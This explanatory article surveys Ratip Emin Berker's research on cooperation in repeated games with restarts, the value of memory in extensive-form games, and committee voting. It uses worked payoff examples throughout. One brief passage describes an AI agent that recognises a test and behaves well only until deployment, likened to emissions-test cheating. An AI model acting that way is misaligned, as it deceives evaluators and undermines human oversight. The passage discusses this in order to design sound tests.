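# Ratip Emin Berker: education, doctoral study and research in game theory and social choice

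## Education, doctoral study and collaborators

Ratip Emin Berker is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Berker works on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and on social choice, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Berker's papers on games cover cooperation between strangers who may change partners at will, and what a player gains or loses by remembering. The papers on voting cover elections in which some candidates are nearly identical, the choice of voting rule and, since late 2025, the election of committees.

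### Harvard and Carnegie Mellon

Most of the biographical record comes from Berker's own account in a profile dated January 10, 2025, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. By then Berker had graduated summa cum laude from Harvard University with a joint degree in Chemistry and Physics and Mathematics, a secondary field (roughly, a minor) in Neuroscience, and a concurrent master's in Computer Science. Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist known for work on voting and fair division, mentored Berker there. The profile does not give years for the degrees or the start of the doctorate.

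The two earliest papers in the online bibliography *Ratip Emin Berker* are from 2022. One, "Obvious Independence of Clones", is about voting. The other is a cryptography paper on bounded distance decoding, the problem of finding the point in a many-dimensional grid that is nearest to a given point known to lie close to the grid.

In January 2025 Berker was a PhD student in Carnegie Mellon's Computer Science Department, advised by Vincent Conitzer, and a member of Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). The earliest joint paper listed on Conitzer's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, appeared in 2024. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026), whose title page is dated October 14, 2026, lists the same two affiliations for Berker.

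Conitzer also studied at both universities, earning a Harvard degree in applied mathematics and a Carnegie Mellon doctorate in computer science, according to Carnegie Mellon University. FOCAL's stated goal is to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with an emphasis on getting them to cooperate. On the Future of Life Institute's page *Prof Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer says such agents need their own theory because designers can make them fundamentally unlike human agents. This may open new ways out of situations where everybody ends up worse off than necessary, but Conitzer adds that it also makes researchers' intuitions about games, decisions and even the forming of beliefs start to fail. One of Conitzer's papers from 2023, for instance, is about players who can simulate one another, which programs might be able to do but people cannot.

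The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, chose Berker for the first cohort of its PhD fellowship. It had 177 applications and announced sixteen fellows, so about one applicant in eleven succeeded. Staff and outside experts judged the applications in two stages, looking at the likely impact of the proposed research, academic record, and interest in problems that arise among many agents. Emanuel Tewolde, another of Conitzer's students and a frequent co-author of Berker's, was in the same cohort. (Conitzer is an adviser to the foundation.)

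According to the profile, Berker aims to use game theory and social choice to achieve cooperation among many agents, especially when their number is "ex ante unclear", or not known beforehand. This last condition is unusual, because textbook games start from a fixed list of players and textbook elections from a fixed list of candidates. But traders in an online marketplace come and go under new names, and nobody knows how many similar candidates will stand in an open election.

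### Games, votes and hard problems

A game, in this literature, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *CoopEval*, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
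|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 for you, 2 for the other | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
| **You defect** | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

Cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Defecting gives you 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. The same holds for the other player, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 by cooperating.

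That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could switch to defection and go from 2 to 3. The definition does not depend on whether the outcome is good. A game may also have several equilibria, some much better for everyone than others, which raises the practical question of whether anyone can compute the best one.

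Much of the research around FOCAL concerns changes to a game's surroundings that make cooperation an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues tested four on language models: repeating the game with the same partner, giving players a record of a new partner's past conduct, letting them hand the decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts with payments attached. Without any of these, the recent models they tested defected throughout. Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply once partners varied, which is roughly the situation that Berker's first paper with Conitzer treats mathematically.

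A voting rule is a function that turns voters' rankings into a winner, a set of winners or a ranking. Suppose nine voters rank candidates A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, B, A. If the candidate with the most first places wins, A wins with four. If the rule instead removes the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes, C drops out, both of C's voters move to B, and B beats A by five to four. The rankings are the same in both cases and only the rule differs, which is why people who study voting argue about the properties a rule should have.

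A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no efficient general algorithm is known. One example is deciding whether any of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. If the list is 5, 11, 14, 23, 30 and 38 and the total is 60, there are only 64 selections to try, and 5, 11, 14 and 30 is a solution. With sixty numbers there are more than a billion billion selections. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but none known is fast in every case when the numbers themselves are very large. NP-hardness describes the general problem, and many particular cases are easy. A researcher who has proved a problem NP-hard often then looks for special cases that can be solved quickly, or for a slightly weaker question that can be answered quickly.

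### Co-authors and papers

ML Anthology's *Conitzer, Vincent* page and dblp list Berker's main conference papers with Conitzer, along with their authors. The table adds three other papers. The venues are conferences, as is usual in computer science. AAAI and IJCAI cover artificial intelligence in general, ICML and ICLR cover machine learning, and EC covers economics and computation.

| Venue | Paper | Berker's co-authors |
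|---|---|---|
| IJCAI 2024 | Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts | Vincent Conitzer |
| AAAI 2025 | The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games | Ioannis Anagnostides, Vincent Conitzer, Tuomas Sandholm, Emanuel Tewolde |
| ICML 2025 | Expected Variational Inequalities | Ioannis Anagnostides, Vincent Conitzer, Gabriele Farina, Tuomas Sandholm, Emanuel Tewolde, Brian Hu Zhang |
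| EC 2025 | Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability | The same six |
| EC 2025 | From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency | Sílvia Casacuberta, Isaac Robinson, Christopher Ong, Vincent Conitzer, Edith Elkind |
| IJCAI 2025 | Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts | Henry Fleischmann, Kiriaki Fragkia |
| AAAI 2026 | On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness | Lirong Xia and others |
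| ICLR 2026 | Designing Rules to Pick a Rule | Ben Armstrong, Vincent Conitzer, Nihar Shah |
| Preprint, 2026 | MILP the Gap | Itai Zilberstein, Ruben Martins |

Several of these people had worked with Conitzer long before Berker did. Sandholm and Conitzer have published together since 2002, Procaccia, Berker's mentor at Harvard, published a paper with Conitzer in 2009, and Elkind and Conitzer co-wrote a 2015 paper on fair committees with others. Conitzer did not co-write the second restarts paper. Fragkia, who did, is a Carnegie Mellon doctoral student under Nina Balcan and, according to the personal page *Kiriaki (Korinna) Fragkia*, received the same Cooperative AI fellowship in February 2026. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) cites both restarts papers and extends the model to evolutionary game theory, where strategies that earn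 more spread through a population.

"Expected Variational Inequalities" studies a relaxed version of the variational inequality, the problem of finding a point from which no permitted small move is an improvement. Many equilibrium problems have this form, but no known method solves all variational inequalities efficiently. The seven authors look instead for a probability distribution over points that meets the condition on average, and prove that an efficient algorithm can always find one under general conditions. The companion paper at EC applies related methods to games and determines how large a set of possible deviations an equilibrium can guard against before computing it becomes impractical.

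### Electing committees

In the two most recent voting projects, Berker and co-authors use a computer to search for elections that go as badly as possible. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) is about elections that fill several seats by approval voting, in which each voter marks the candidates they find acceptable. A committee is in the core if no group of voters could do better with its fair share of the seats. For example, if there are ten seats, a group with 30% of the voters has a fair share of three. If three candidates would give each voter in the group more approved members than the whole elected committee does, that committee is not in the core.

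Berker and colleagues studied whether a core committee always exists, using automated reasoning to prove bounds on how far an election can be from having one. A later paper by other researchers, *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* (2026), proves the result in its title. OpenAI's Codex helped explore the proof, which comes with exact certificates that anyone can recheck. Zilberstein and colleagues report that Becker and colleagues proved in 2026 that core committees exist for approval elections in general.

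When voters rank candidates instead of approving them, some elections have no core committee. *MILP the Gap* studies how close to that ideal one can always come, a question still open in October 2026. The difficulty goes back to the Condorcet paradox, in which every candidate would lose to some other candidate by a majority. Zilberstein and colleagues illustrate it with six voters and six candidates. The first voter ranks the candidates 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the second 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, and so on around the circle. Whichever candidate wins, five of the six voters prefer the candidate just before the winner in the circle. For example, five voters prefer candidate 6 to candidate 1.

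Now suppose two candidates, 1 and 4, are elected. Only voters who prefer an outsider to both members count against this pair. Candidates 3 and 6 each have two such voters, and no other candidate has more than one, so the largest opposing group has shrunk from five voters to two. A committee is a Condorcet winning set if, for every outsider, fewer than half of all voters prefer that outsider to all of its members.

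Such a committee does not always exist with two seats. One always exists with five, a result that Zilberstein and colleagues credit to Song and colleagues (2026), but nobody knows whether three or four seats are always enough. The broader conjecture is that a committee of *k* seats can always be chosen so that the share of voters who rebel is at most about 2/(*k* + 1), which is a half for three seats and a third for five. Known examples show that no general guarantee can be better than that.

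Earlier researchers used computers to search for counterexamples voter by voter, testing elections with at most twelve voters. Zilberstein and colleagues instead describe an electorate by the share of people who hold each possible ranking, so one calculation covers electorates of every size. The program picks one outsider to challenge each possible committee, then adjusts the shares to make the weakest challenge as strong as possible. This produces the worst possible election for that number of candidates and seats. If fewer than half the voters back the challenger to the best committee even in that election, a Condorcet winning set always exists.

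The computation is demanding because eight candidates can be ranked in 40,320 ways. Zilberstein and colleagues reduced this to 6,720 cases by noticing that, for a committee of three, the order of a voter's bottom three places never matters, because any outsider ranked there must have at least one committee member above. There are also 280 yes-or-no choices of challenger. Programs that mix such choices with ordinary quantities (the "MILP" of the title is mixed-integer linear programming) are NP-hard in general, so the approach quickly becomes impractical as candidates are added.

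Every election with fewer than nine candidates has a Condorcet winning set of any size from three up, and the conjectured bound of 2/(*k* + 1) holds. They also proved by hand that the bound holds for any number of candidates if the committee includes at least eight-ninths of them. Committees elected in practice include a much smaller share of the candidates, but this is the first result to match the conjecture over a whole range of this kind.

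In the paper, Zilberstein and colleagues also name the evaluation and alignment of AI among the uses of social choice, where the "voters" may be benchmark tests and the "candidates" AI models or their outputs. They write that generative AI has become increasingly successful at settling conjectures about voting, but that its proofs can be hard to verify, whereas an exhaustive search produces a certificate that others can check independently.

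## Cooperation between strangers who can change partners

Two players who meet once in a prisoner's dilemma both defect. If the same two meet repeatedly, they can do better, because each can punish the other later for defecting. Berker's first paper with Conitzer, *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024), is about what happens when players are free to leave. It illustrates the problem with a game that has three actions: defection (D) and two ways of cooperating (C1 and C2).

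| Your partner plays | You get, if you play the same | You get, at best, from anything else |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | 4 | 0 |
| **C1** | 5 | 11 |
| **C2** | 8 | 14 |

A player gets the 11 or the 14 by playing D against a partner who cooperates, and the partner gets 0. D is the best reply to any move, so in a single round both players choose D and get 4 each.

Now suppose the same two players must play each other forever. They agree to play C2 in every round, and each will switch to D for good if the other ever does anything else (the grim trigger strategy). A player who defects gets 14 instead of 8 once, a gain of 6, but gets at least 4 less in every round after that. After two rounds of punishment, the player has lost more than the 6 gained, so a player who cares enough about the future keeps playing C2.

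The threat of punishment does not deter defection in a large pool of anonymous players. A player can take 14 from one partner, leave before the punishment starts, and do the same to the next partner, who cannot know what happened. Berker and Conitzer call such players serial defectors. Their examples of pairs within a larger pool are monogamous relationships, employers and employees, and two-person research collaborations. They say the problem is especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which might hide their identity more easily than people.

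### A plan that punishes by starting over

Berker and Conitzer's remedy is to make the start of every relationship unrewarding. Everyone in the pool follows the same planned sequence of actions. If a player departs from the plan, their partner leaves, and both have to begin the sequence again with someone new. No harsher punishment would work, because a player facing one would leave.

For the game above, one such plan is D, then C1, then C2 forever, which pays 4, 5, 8, 8 and so on. The two opening rounds are the hazing period, and 8 is the goal value. A player who restarts has to sit through the opening rounds again and loses 4 in the first (8 − 4) and 3 in the second (8 − 5). The plan is stable for patient players, meaning that it is a Nash equilibrium, if in every round

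*payoff forgone in earlier rounds, measured against 8 > deviation payoff in this round − 8.*

| Round | Planned payoff | Forgone so far | Deviation payoff − 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | −8 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 and later | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The inequality holds narrowly in every row, and both opening rounds are necessary. Without D, the plan would begin with C1, and a serial defector would collect 11 from each new partner. Without C1, the payoffs would be 4, 8, 8 and so on, and a player who defected in every second round would average (4 + 14)/2 = 9, which is more than 8. The inequality has to be strict because the gain from deviating comes before the loss, so even a slightly impatient player would deviate if the two sides were equal.

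This plan works only if the players are patient enough, with a discount factor of about 0.9 or more. The discount factor is the weight a player gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now.

Many other plans are also stable. At a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, everyone could play D for eleven rounds and C1 forever after. That plan has a total discounted value of 43.1, against 73.3 for D, C1, C2, C2 and so on. The hazing can also be longer than necessary. Playing two rounds of D before C2 would be stable, but each player would forgo 8 instead of 7. Berker and Conitzer ask how to find the best plan in any given game.

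### Finding the cheapest hazing period

They first prove that the best plan always ends in one payoff repeated forever. Any stable plan has a first round in which its highest payoff appears. If the pair repeats that round's action from then on, they never earn less than they would have under the original plan, and the temptation to deviate is the same as in that round, where the plan was already stable. When players are patient enough, the repeated payoff is also the highest that the game offers two players who choose the same action. The good plans therefore differ only in how much the players forgo before they reach that payoff.

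Each action has a hazing cost (the goal value minus its payoff) and a threshold (its deviation payoff minus the goal value). Players can safely use an action only once the hazing costs they have incurred add up to more than its threshold. The remaining problem is to exceed the goal action's threshold with the smallest possible total hazing cost.

Berker and Conitzer prove that this is NP-hard by turning subset-sum, the problem of reaching a target exactly by adding numbers from a list (here with repeats allowed), into a game. Each number becomes the amount of hazing in one action, every such action is safe from the start, and the total hazing must be at least the target. The smallest total that meets this requirement equals the target if and only if some combination of the numbers adds up to it. For example, with the numbers 6 and 10 and a target of 23, the smallest total is 24, so no combination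 makes 23. A fast method for every hazing problem would therefore also solve subset-sum quickly.

The hardness is "weak", meaning that the problem is hard only when the payoffs are enormous numbers. For moderate payoffs an exact method works well. Whether an action is safe depends only on the total forgone so far, not on the order of the earlier actions, so a computer can work backwards through the possible totals and record the best next action at each one (dynamic programming). In the example the players must forgo at least 7. From 0 only D is safe, and it takes them to 4. From 4, another D would take them to 8, while C1 takes them to exactly 7, so C1 is better. The running time grows with the number of actions multiplied by the threshold of the goal action. Computer scientists call this pseudo-polynomial because the time depends on the size of the numbers and not just on how many digits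 they have.

A good plan need not improve steadily from round to round. Suppose the players must forgo more than 10 in total. With one action they forgo 5, and it is safe from the start. With another they forgo 6, but it is safe only after they have forgone more than 4. If they play the first action and then the second, they forgo 11, although the second round is worse than the first. The best plan that never gets worse uses the first action three times, and they forgo 15.

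However, players can always arrange a best plan in order of thresholds, with all repetitions of an action together. Berker and Conitzer use this for a second exact method, an integer program that only has to find how many times each action appears. They also give an approximation scheme that finds a plan whose hazing cost is at most a chosen percentage above the minimum. It rounds the larger costs to a coarse scale, which leaves few totals to track, and fills any remaining gap with an action whose cost is small. For *n* actions and an error of ε, its running time grows roughly as *n*/ε², however large the payoffs are.

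They timed the methods on randomly generated games, averaging 5,000 trials for each measurement. Joint payoffs ranged from 0 to 30, and the largest possible deviation payoff varied. Dynamic programming was faster than the integer program when deviation payoffs were small, but it slowed down as they grew, while the integer program did not. With 30 actions, the two took the same time when the maximum deviation payoff reached about 1,500. That is an extreme temptation, because if the goal value is 30, the hazing has to last at least 50 rounds to offset a deviation payoff of 1,500, as each round can take away at most 30. The hardness result is therefore little obstacle in practice for games with less extreme deviation payoffs.

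### Taking turns

All of this assumes that both partners do the same thing in every round. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a project has two tasks and succeeds only if each partner does a different one. No stable plan exists if both partners must always choose the same task, but without that requirement, one can do the first task and the other the second forever.

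Taking turns defecting can also give both players a higher average payoff than cooperating every round. In another of their games, two players get 8 each if both cooperate fully, 2 each if both cooperate partially and 1 each if both defect. A defector gets 17 against a full cooperator, who gets 0. After opening rounds that give each player 1 and then 2, the pair could cooperate fully forever and get 8 each per round. If they instead alternated between defecting and cooperating fully, with one defecting while the other cooperated, they would average (0 + 17)/2 = 8.5 each.

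A player might take the 17 and leave before their turn to get 0. Doing this at the first opportunity with one partner after another would yield an average of (1 + 2 + 17)/3, or about 6.7, so the hazing is enough to prevent it. If the 1 were the only opening round, the average would be 9 and the arrangement would collapse. The definition of stability therefore has to rule out gains from leaving early, which was not an issue in the symmetric model, as well as gains from breaking the plan.

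When partners can take different roles, the hazing that sacrifices the least total payoff may treat them unequally, even in a symmetric game. In a game that Fleischmann and colleagues call "Nose Goes", each player gets 99 if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 100, so very little hazing is needed. The smallest sacrifice is a single round in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 50. Compared with mutual cooperation, they lose 143 in total, and the player who gets 5 bears 94 of that. A round in which both get nothing would be fair, but they would lose 198.

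Hazing cannot make every goal achievable. Fleischmann and colleagues show that a goal is achievable if, for some pair of actions, each player would get less from deviating than their average payoff from the goal. The hazing consists of repeating that pair of actions until the players have forgone enough payoff. If every pair of actions lets some player get more than that average by deviating, that player can deviate in the first round with one partner after another, so the goal is unachievable. Rock-paper-scissors and the two-action game of matching pennies have no stable plan when players cannot randomise.

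Finding the optimal hazing remains NP-hard, again by reduction from subset-sum. A round can now give one player a higher payoff than the goal does, which undoes some of that player's hazing. The best plan could in principle build up a huge amount of hazing for both players and then undo most of it, so a search has no obvious place to stop.

This cannot happen if the goal maximises the two players' combined payoff. No round can then give the pair a higher combined payoff than the goal does, so their combined hazing never falls. For this case, Fleischmann and colleagues give a pseudo-polynomial algorithm that explores pairs of totals, one per player, and discards any pair whose sum exceeds that of a plan already known to work. The algorithm still works if players are assigned roles at random each time they find a new partner. It also extends to more than two players, but its running time grows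 exponentially with the number of players.

### Do strangers go through with the hazing?

Economists had studied cooperation with rematching since the 1990s, mostly in particular settings such as lending or the prisoner's dilemma. Berker and Conitzer add a way to compute the best plan for an arbitrary game. The older literature is a good place to look for problems with the assumptions, and the most serious problem concerns the shared plan.

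Suppose everybody else opens with D and C1, and two people who have just met consider skipping straight to C2. Each would gain 7. Neither would then want to cheat, since cheating gains 6 but leads to two hazing rounds with somebody else, which lose 7. So they skip the hazing. But if every new couple does the same, nobody goes through hazing, and serial defection becomes worthwhile again. Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, identified this incentive to skip the unrewarding start, and Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, explain how it eventually destroys the norm. The stability condition in the two restarts papers doesn't rule out partners skipping the hazing together, because it covers only players who deviate alone.

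The economists solve this problem by making people uncertain about their partners. Kranton finds that the incentive to skip a cautious start disappears if new partners are unsure enough how much the other values the future. In Ghosh and Ray's model, some people are impatient and always cheat for the short-term gain, so a couple wants to start cautiously to protect itself, much as a lender might begin with a small test loan. If there are enough cheats, the couple's own interest no longer conflicts with the most efficient norm. Ghosh and Ray's *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (1995) had already argued that, paradoxically, impatient people make cooperation possible.

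Berker and Conitzer leave private information of this kind to future work. They suggest that if a few people benefit greatly from defecting in the first round, letting them do so repeatedly may be better than imposing heavy hazing on everyone.

A population may also do better if its members follow different plans. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) studies players who may die in any round, after which the survivor must look for a new partner and go through the opening again. Hazing therefore recurs, whereas in the restarts model a player who keeps to the plan goes through it only once.

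In one of Berker and Conitzer's examples, mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 55, and a population in which everyone defects for one round before cooperating averages just under 50. If nearly nine-tenths of the population cooperate at once and the rest defect first, the average is about 54. The risk of meeting someone who defects first is enough to discourage people from leaving a good partner. "Optimal" in the paper's title therefore refers to the best plan when everyone follows the same one.

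Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara also described an equilibrium in which partners take turns defecting, seventeen years before Fleischmann and colleagues did. After the hazing, some players cooperate and others defect. If one partner cooperates and the other defects, they alternate from then on, so their first choices after the hazing determine who defects first. Fleischmann and colleagues take the roles as given, but their method applies to games in general.

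### Reputation and the supply of partners

Ghosh and Ray argue that the assumption that nobody knows a newcomer's past best fits economies in transition, since villagers hear about one another's disputes and rich countries keep credit records. The evidence they cite from such economies resembles hazing. Studies in Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar, for example, found that terms improve as a business relationship gets older. In *A model of trust building with anonymous re-matching*, Wei (2019) derives the same pattern for loans, whose sizes rise throughout the relationship if people are patient and likely enough to find new partners.

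Even a little information reduces the need for hazing. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* shows that letters from former partners shorten the trust-building period even though nobody can verify their contents. Berker and Conitzer suggest that players might choose to reveal their history to show that their former partner was the one who defected.

The model also needs players to leave a partner who defects. Fleischmann and colleagues cite simulations by Leung, Turrini and others in which most learning agents came to adopt this rule. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo had found in *Leave and let leave* (2014) that the option to leave is alone enough for cooperation to evolve.

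Finally, there have to be plenty of partners. In a small population, a defection can spread from pair to pair until it comes back to the person who started it, and Ghosh and Ray note that fear of this alone may lead sufficiently patient players to cooperate. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that if players often fail to find a new partner, they can cooperate from the first round, just as the fear of unemployment can keep people working hard. In Berker and Conitzer's game, if every change of partner meant one round with a payoff of 0, a serial defector would average (14 + 0)/2 = 7, less than the 8 from staying, so hazing would be unnecessary.

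## What a player gains or loses by remembering

In the restarts model, players remember everything that has happened with their current partner. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) find that this kind of memory can help players a great deal, but that in some games it leaves everybody worse off.

They describe a game as a tree (its "extensive form"). At each branching point, either a player chooses what happens next or it is random, as in a coin toss, and every path ends in payoffs. An information set is a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart, so the player must behave the same way at all of them. Poker players, for example, cannot base a bet on cards they have not seen.

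Under imperfect recall, a player may forget information they once had, whereas poker players never had the information hidden from them. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a penalty taker who chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets that choice, and chooses again just before the kick. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match.

Absentmindedness is imperfect recall in which a player can reach the same information set more than once in one play of the game. The standard example is a driver who passes several identical exits and cannot remember having passed any. Suppose there are three exits and the driver gets 6 for taking the third and nothing otherwise. The driver gets nothing by always exiting or never exiting, so the best strategy is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, for an expected payoff of 6 × (2/3)² × (1/3),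 or about 0.89.

### Why anyone would build a forgetful player

Designers can decide what an AI system forgets, whereas it is hard to predict what people will forget. Poker programs are an early example. The full game is too large to solve, so programs solve a compressed version, and they forget unimportant details of the past so they can model the present in more detail. Tewolde and colleagues note that this kind of forgetting was a key component of the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em.

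A team whose members cannot communicate is also equivalent to a single player who forgets what one member knew when the next has to act.

Privacy is another reason to forget. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues describe a medical AI system that looks for blood donors. People may not want to tell it about their health unless it deletes what it learns about unsuitable candidates.

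The same paper discusses testing AI agents in simulation. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is deployed, much as software in some Volkswagen diesels detected emissions tests. The test is informative only if the agent cannot tell it from the real world and forgets whether it has already been tested.

### Separating memory from other information

Measuring the value of memory requires giving the player memory and nothing else. Berker and colleagues illustrate this with a game that starts with a fair coin toss, which the player does not see. After heads, the player gets a payoff of 3 for choosing left and then right. After tails, the player chooses only once and gets 1 for choosing right. The payoff is 0 in all other cases.

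| What the player knows | Best strategy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor any earlier move | Left with probability 1/3 each time | 2/3 |
| Earlier moves, but not the coin | Left, then right if there is a second choice | 3/2 |
| Everything | Left then right after heads, right after tails | 2 |

The last row overstates the benefit of memory, because the player also learns the result of a coin toss they never saw. Berker and colleagues therefore use the refinement in the middle row, which they call the coarsest perfect-recall refinement. It splits an information set only where the player's own history differs, meaning the information sets they visited and the actions they took there. Any other refinement that gives the player perfect recall makes at least these distinctions.

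The value of recall (VoR) is the ratio of the player's utility in the refined game to their utility in the original:

*VoR = utility with perfect recall / utility without it.*

Here the ratio is (3/2)/(2/3) = 2.25. If a game has several equilibria, one also has to specify the kind of equilibrium and whether to take the best or the worst for the player.

Berker and colleagues point out that the value of recall does not perfectly separate memory from information. Suppose the player sees the coin, has only one available action at that moment, and then forgets what they saw. The forgetful player can still play in exactly the same ways, but a player with perfect recall would now remember the coin, so the value of recall rises to 2/(2/3) = 3. The measure therefore depends on whether the modeller describes a player as never having known something or as having forgotten it.

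### The investment bot

Alice has a little money, say 0.1, and can either walk away or trust an investment bot called Bobble. If Alice trusts it, Bobble first goes through a free trial. If Bobble defects during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small amount of compensation. If it cooperates, it gains control of the money and can then cooperate again or take everything.

| What happens | Bobble gets | Alice gets |
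|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bobble defects in the trial | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bobble cooperates in the trial, then defects | 3 | 0 |
| Bobble cooperates both times | 2 | 1 |

If Bobble cannot remember whether the trial is over, it has to cooperate with the same probability *p* at both points. If Alice trusts it, its expected payoff is 2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − *p*². This is highest at *p* = 1, where Bobble always cooperates and gets 2. Trying to steal the money carries too great a risk of defecting in the trial by mistake. Alice therefore trusts Bobble and gets 1.

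With perfect recall, Bobble can cooperate in the trial and defect afterwards, for a payoff of 3. Alice foresees this and walks away, so Bobble gets 0 instead of 2 and Alice gets 0.1 instead of 1. The value of recall is 0/2 = 0. Reducing the initial sum increases Alice's proportional loss without limit.

Alice has to know that Bobble really does forget. A promise to ignore its memory is not enough, because once Bobble has the money, it would rather use that memory. In the restarts model, opening rounds that reduced payoffs made betrayal unprofitable, whereas here forgetting does so without reducing either player's payoff. Berker and colleagues compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey slower.

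### Equilibria for players who forget

With imperfect recall, a game may have no Nash equilibrium. In the penalty game, if either player favours one side, the other player can exploit it. But if the shooter picks a side at random at both decision points, the two choices often don't match. The shooter would do better to pick one side and stick to it, which the goalkeeper could again exploit.

Game theorists therefore also use weaker concepts that treat each information set as a separate decision-maker, who takes the player's behaviour at the others as given. Suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets which, and then chooses again. The payoff is 2 for right twice, 1 for left twice and 0 for one of each. Choosing left twice is an equilibrium in this weaker sense, because changing either choice alone reduces the payoff to 0. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the player could change both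 choices and get 2.

Absentmindedness raises a further question: if the driver considers doing something different at this exit, what will happen at the others? The two standard answers come from rival theories of rational choice:

- **Evidential decision theory (EDT)** treats the present choice as evidence of what the driver does at every exit. A driver who always exits can therefore consider continuing with probability 2/3 throughout, which raises the expected payoff from 0 to 0.89. Always exiting is not an EDT equilibrium.
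- **Causal decision theory (CDT)** treats the change as a single event, because continuing now does not cause the driver to continue later. The driver would only reach the second exit, leave there and still get 0. Always exiting is a CDT equilibrium.

Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. EDT and CDT equilibria are the same if no player is absentminded. The investment-bot result holds under all three concepts.

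Memory can seem to hurt even a player who has no opponent. Suppose a player moves twice and gets 1 for left then left, 0.1 for right then left, and nothing otherwise. If the player forgets the first move, left is always the better second move, so left is also the better first move, and the only EDT or CDT equilibrium pays 1. With perfect recall, the player could plan to go left after starting with right, but right after starting with left. Under that plan, starting with left would pay 0, so the player starts with right and gets 0.1. This is an equilibrium because the player never reaches the left-hand branch, so the bad choice planned there doesn't affect the payoff.

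Berker and colleagues regard this as a defect of the equilibrium concepts, since a lone player can always ignore a memory. They fix it by requiring an equilibrium to be the limit of strategies that take every action with some small probability, and by measuring the gain from a change per visit to the information set. This rules out the foolish plan, because the player now occasionally reaches the left-hand branch, where switching to left gains a full 1. They call the new concept EDT-Nash, and take its counterpart, CDT-Nash, from Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2019). With perfect recall both reduce to Nash equilibrium, so full memory can never hurt a lone player under either. Partial memory still can, and Berker and colleagues give a one-player game in which remembering a little more creates a worse EDT-Nash equilibrium.

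### Where the losses come from

Forgetting can hurt a lone player who plays optimally only if the game involves absentmindedness or chance. Without either, the player can pick the best path through the game tree in advance and assign the right action to each information set along it. Memory then adds nothing, so the value of recall is 1.

**Absentmindedness.** Suppose the path to an ending *z* passes through one information set several times and requires different actions there. The best a forgetful player can do is to choose each action with the frequency at which the path requires it. If the path visits information set *I* a total of *n*(*I*) times and takes action *a* there *n*(*a*) times, the probability of reaching *z* is

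*α(z) = the product, over all such actions, of [n(a)/n(I)]ⁿ⁽ᵃ⁾.*

In games without chance, the value of recall is at most 1/*α*(*z*) for the best ending *z*. The driver has to continue twice and exit once, so *α* is (2/3)² × (1/3) = 4/27, and the bound is 6.75. The bound is exact here, since a driver with perfect recall gets 6 instead of 0.89. The loss grows quickly with the length of the path. If a player has to go left five times and then right five times, memory multiplies the expected payoff by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

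Suppose a chance node selects one of *n* equally likely symbols, and a player who sees it must name it immediately and again later. A player with perfect recall always succeeds, but one who forgets the symbol succeeds only one time in *n*. Berker and colleagues define the branching factor *β*(*h*) of a chance node *h* as a sum over its outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if no chance nodes follow it, and otherwise as the largest branching factor among those that do. For example, if a die is rolled only after a coin lands heads, the coin toss has a branching factor of 6 + 1 = 7.

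Without absentmindedness, the value of recall is at most the largest *β*(*h*) in the game, because a player with perfect recall who follows a fixed plan can reach at most that many different endings. At least one of those endings contributes an average share or more of the expected payoff, and a forgetful player can aim for that one alone.

If a game has both features, the bounds multiply:

*VoR ≤ the maximum of β(h)/α(z) over all chance nodes h and endings z.*

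For the coin game above, the bound is 2/(1/4) = 8, well above the actual value of 2.25. The bound depends only on the tree and the information sets, so it must hold for any payoffs.

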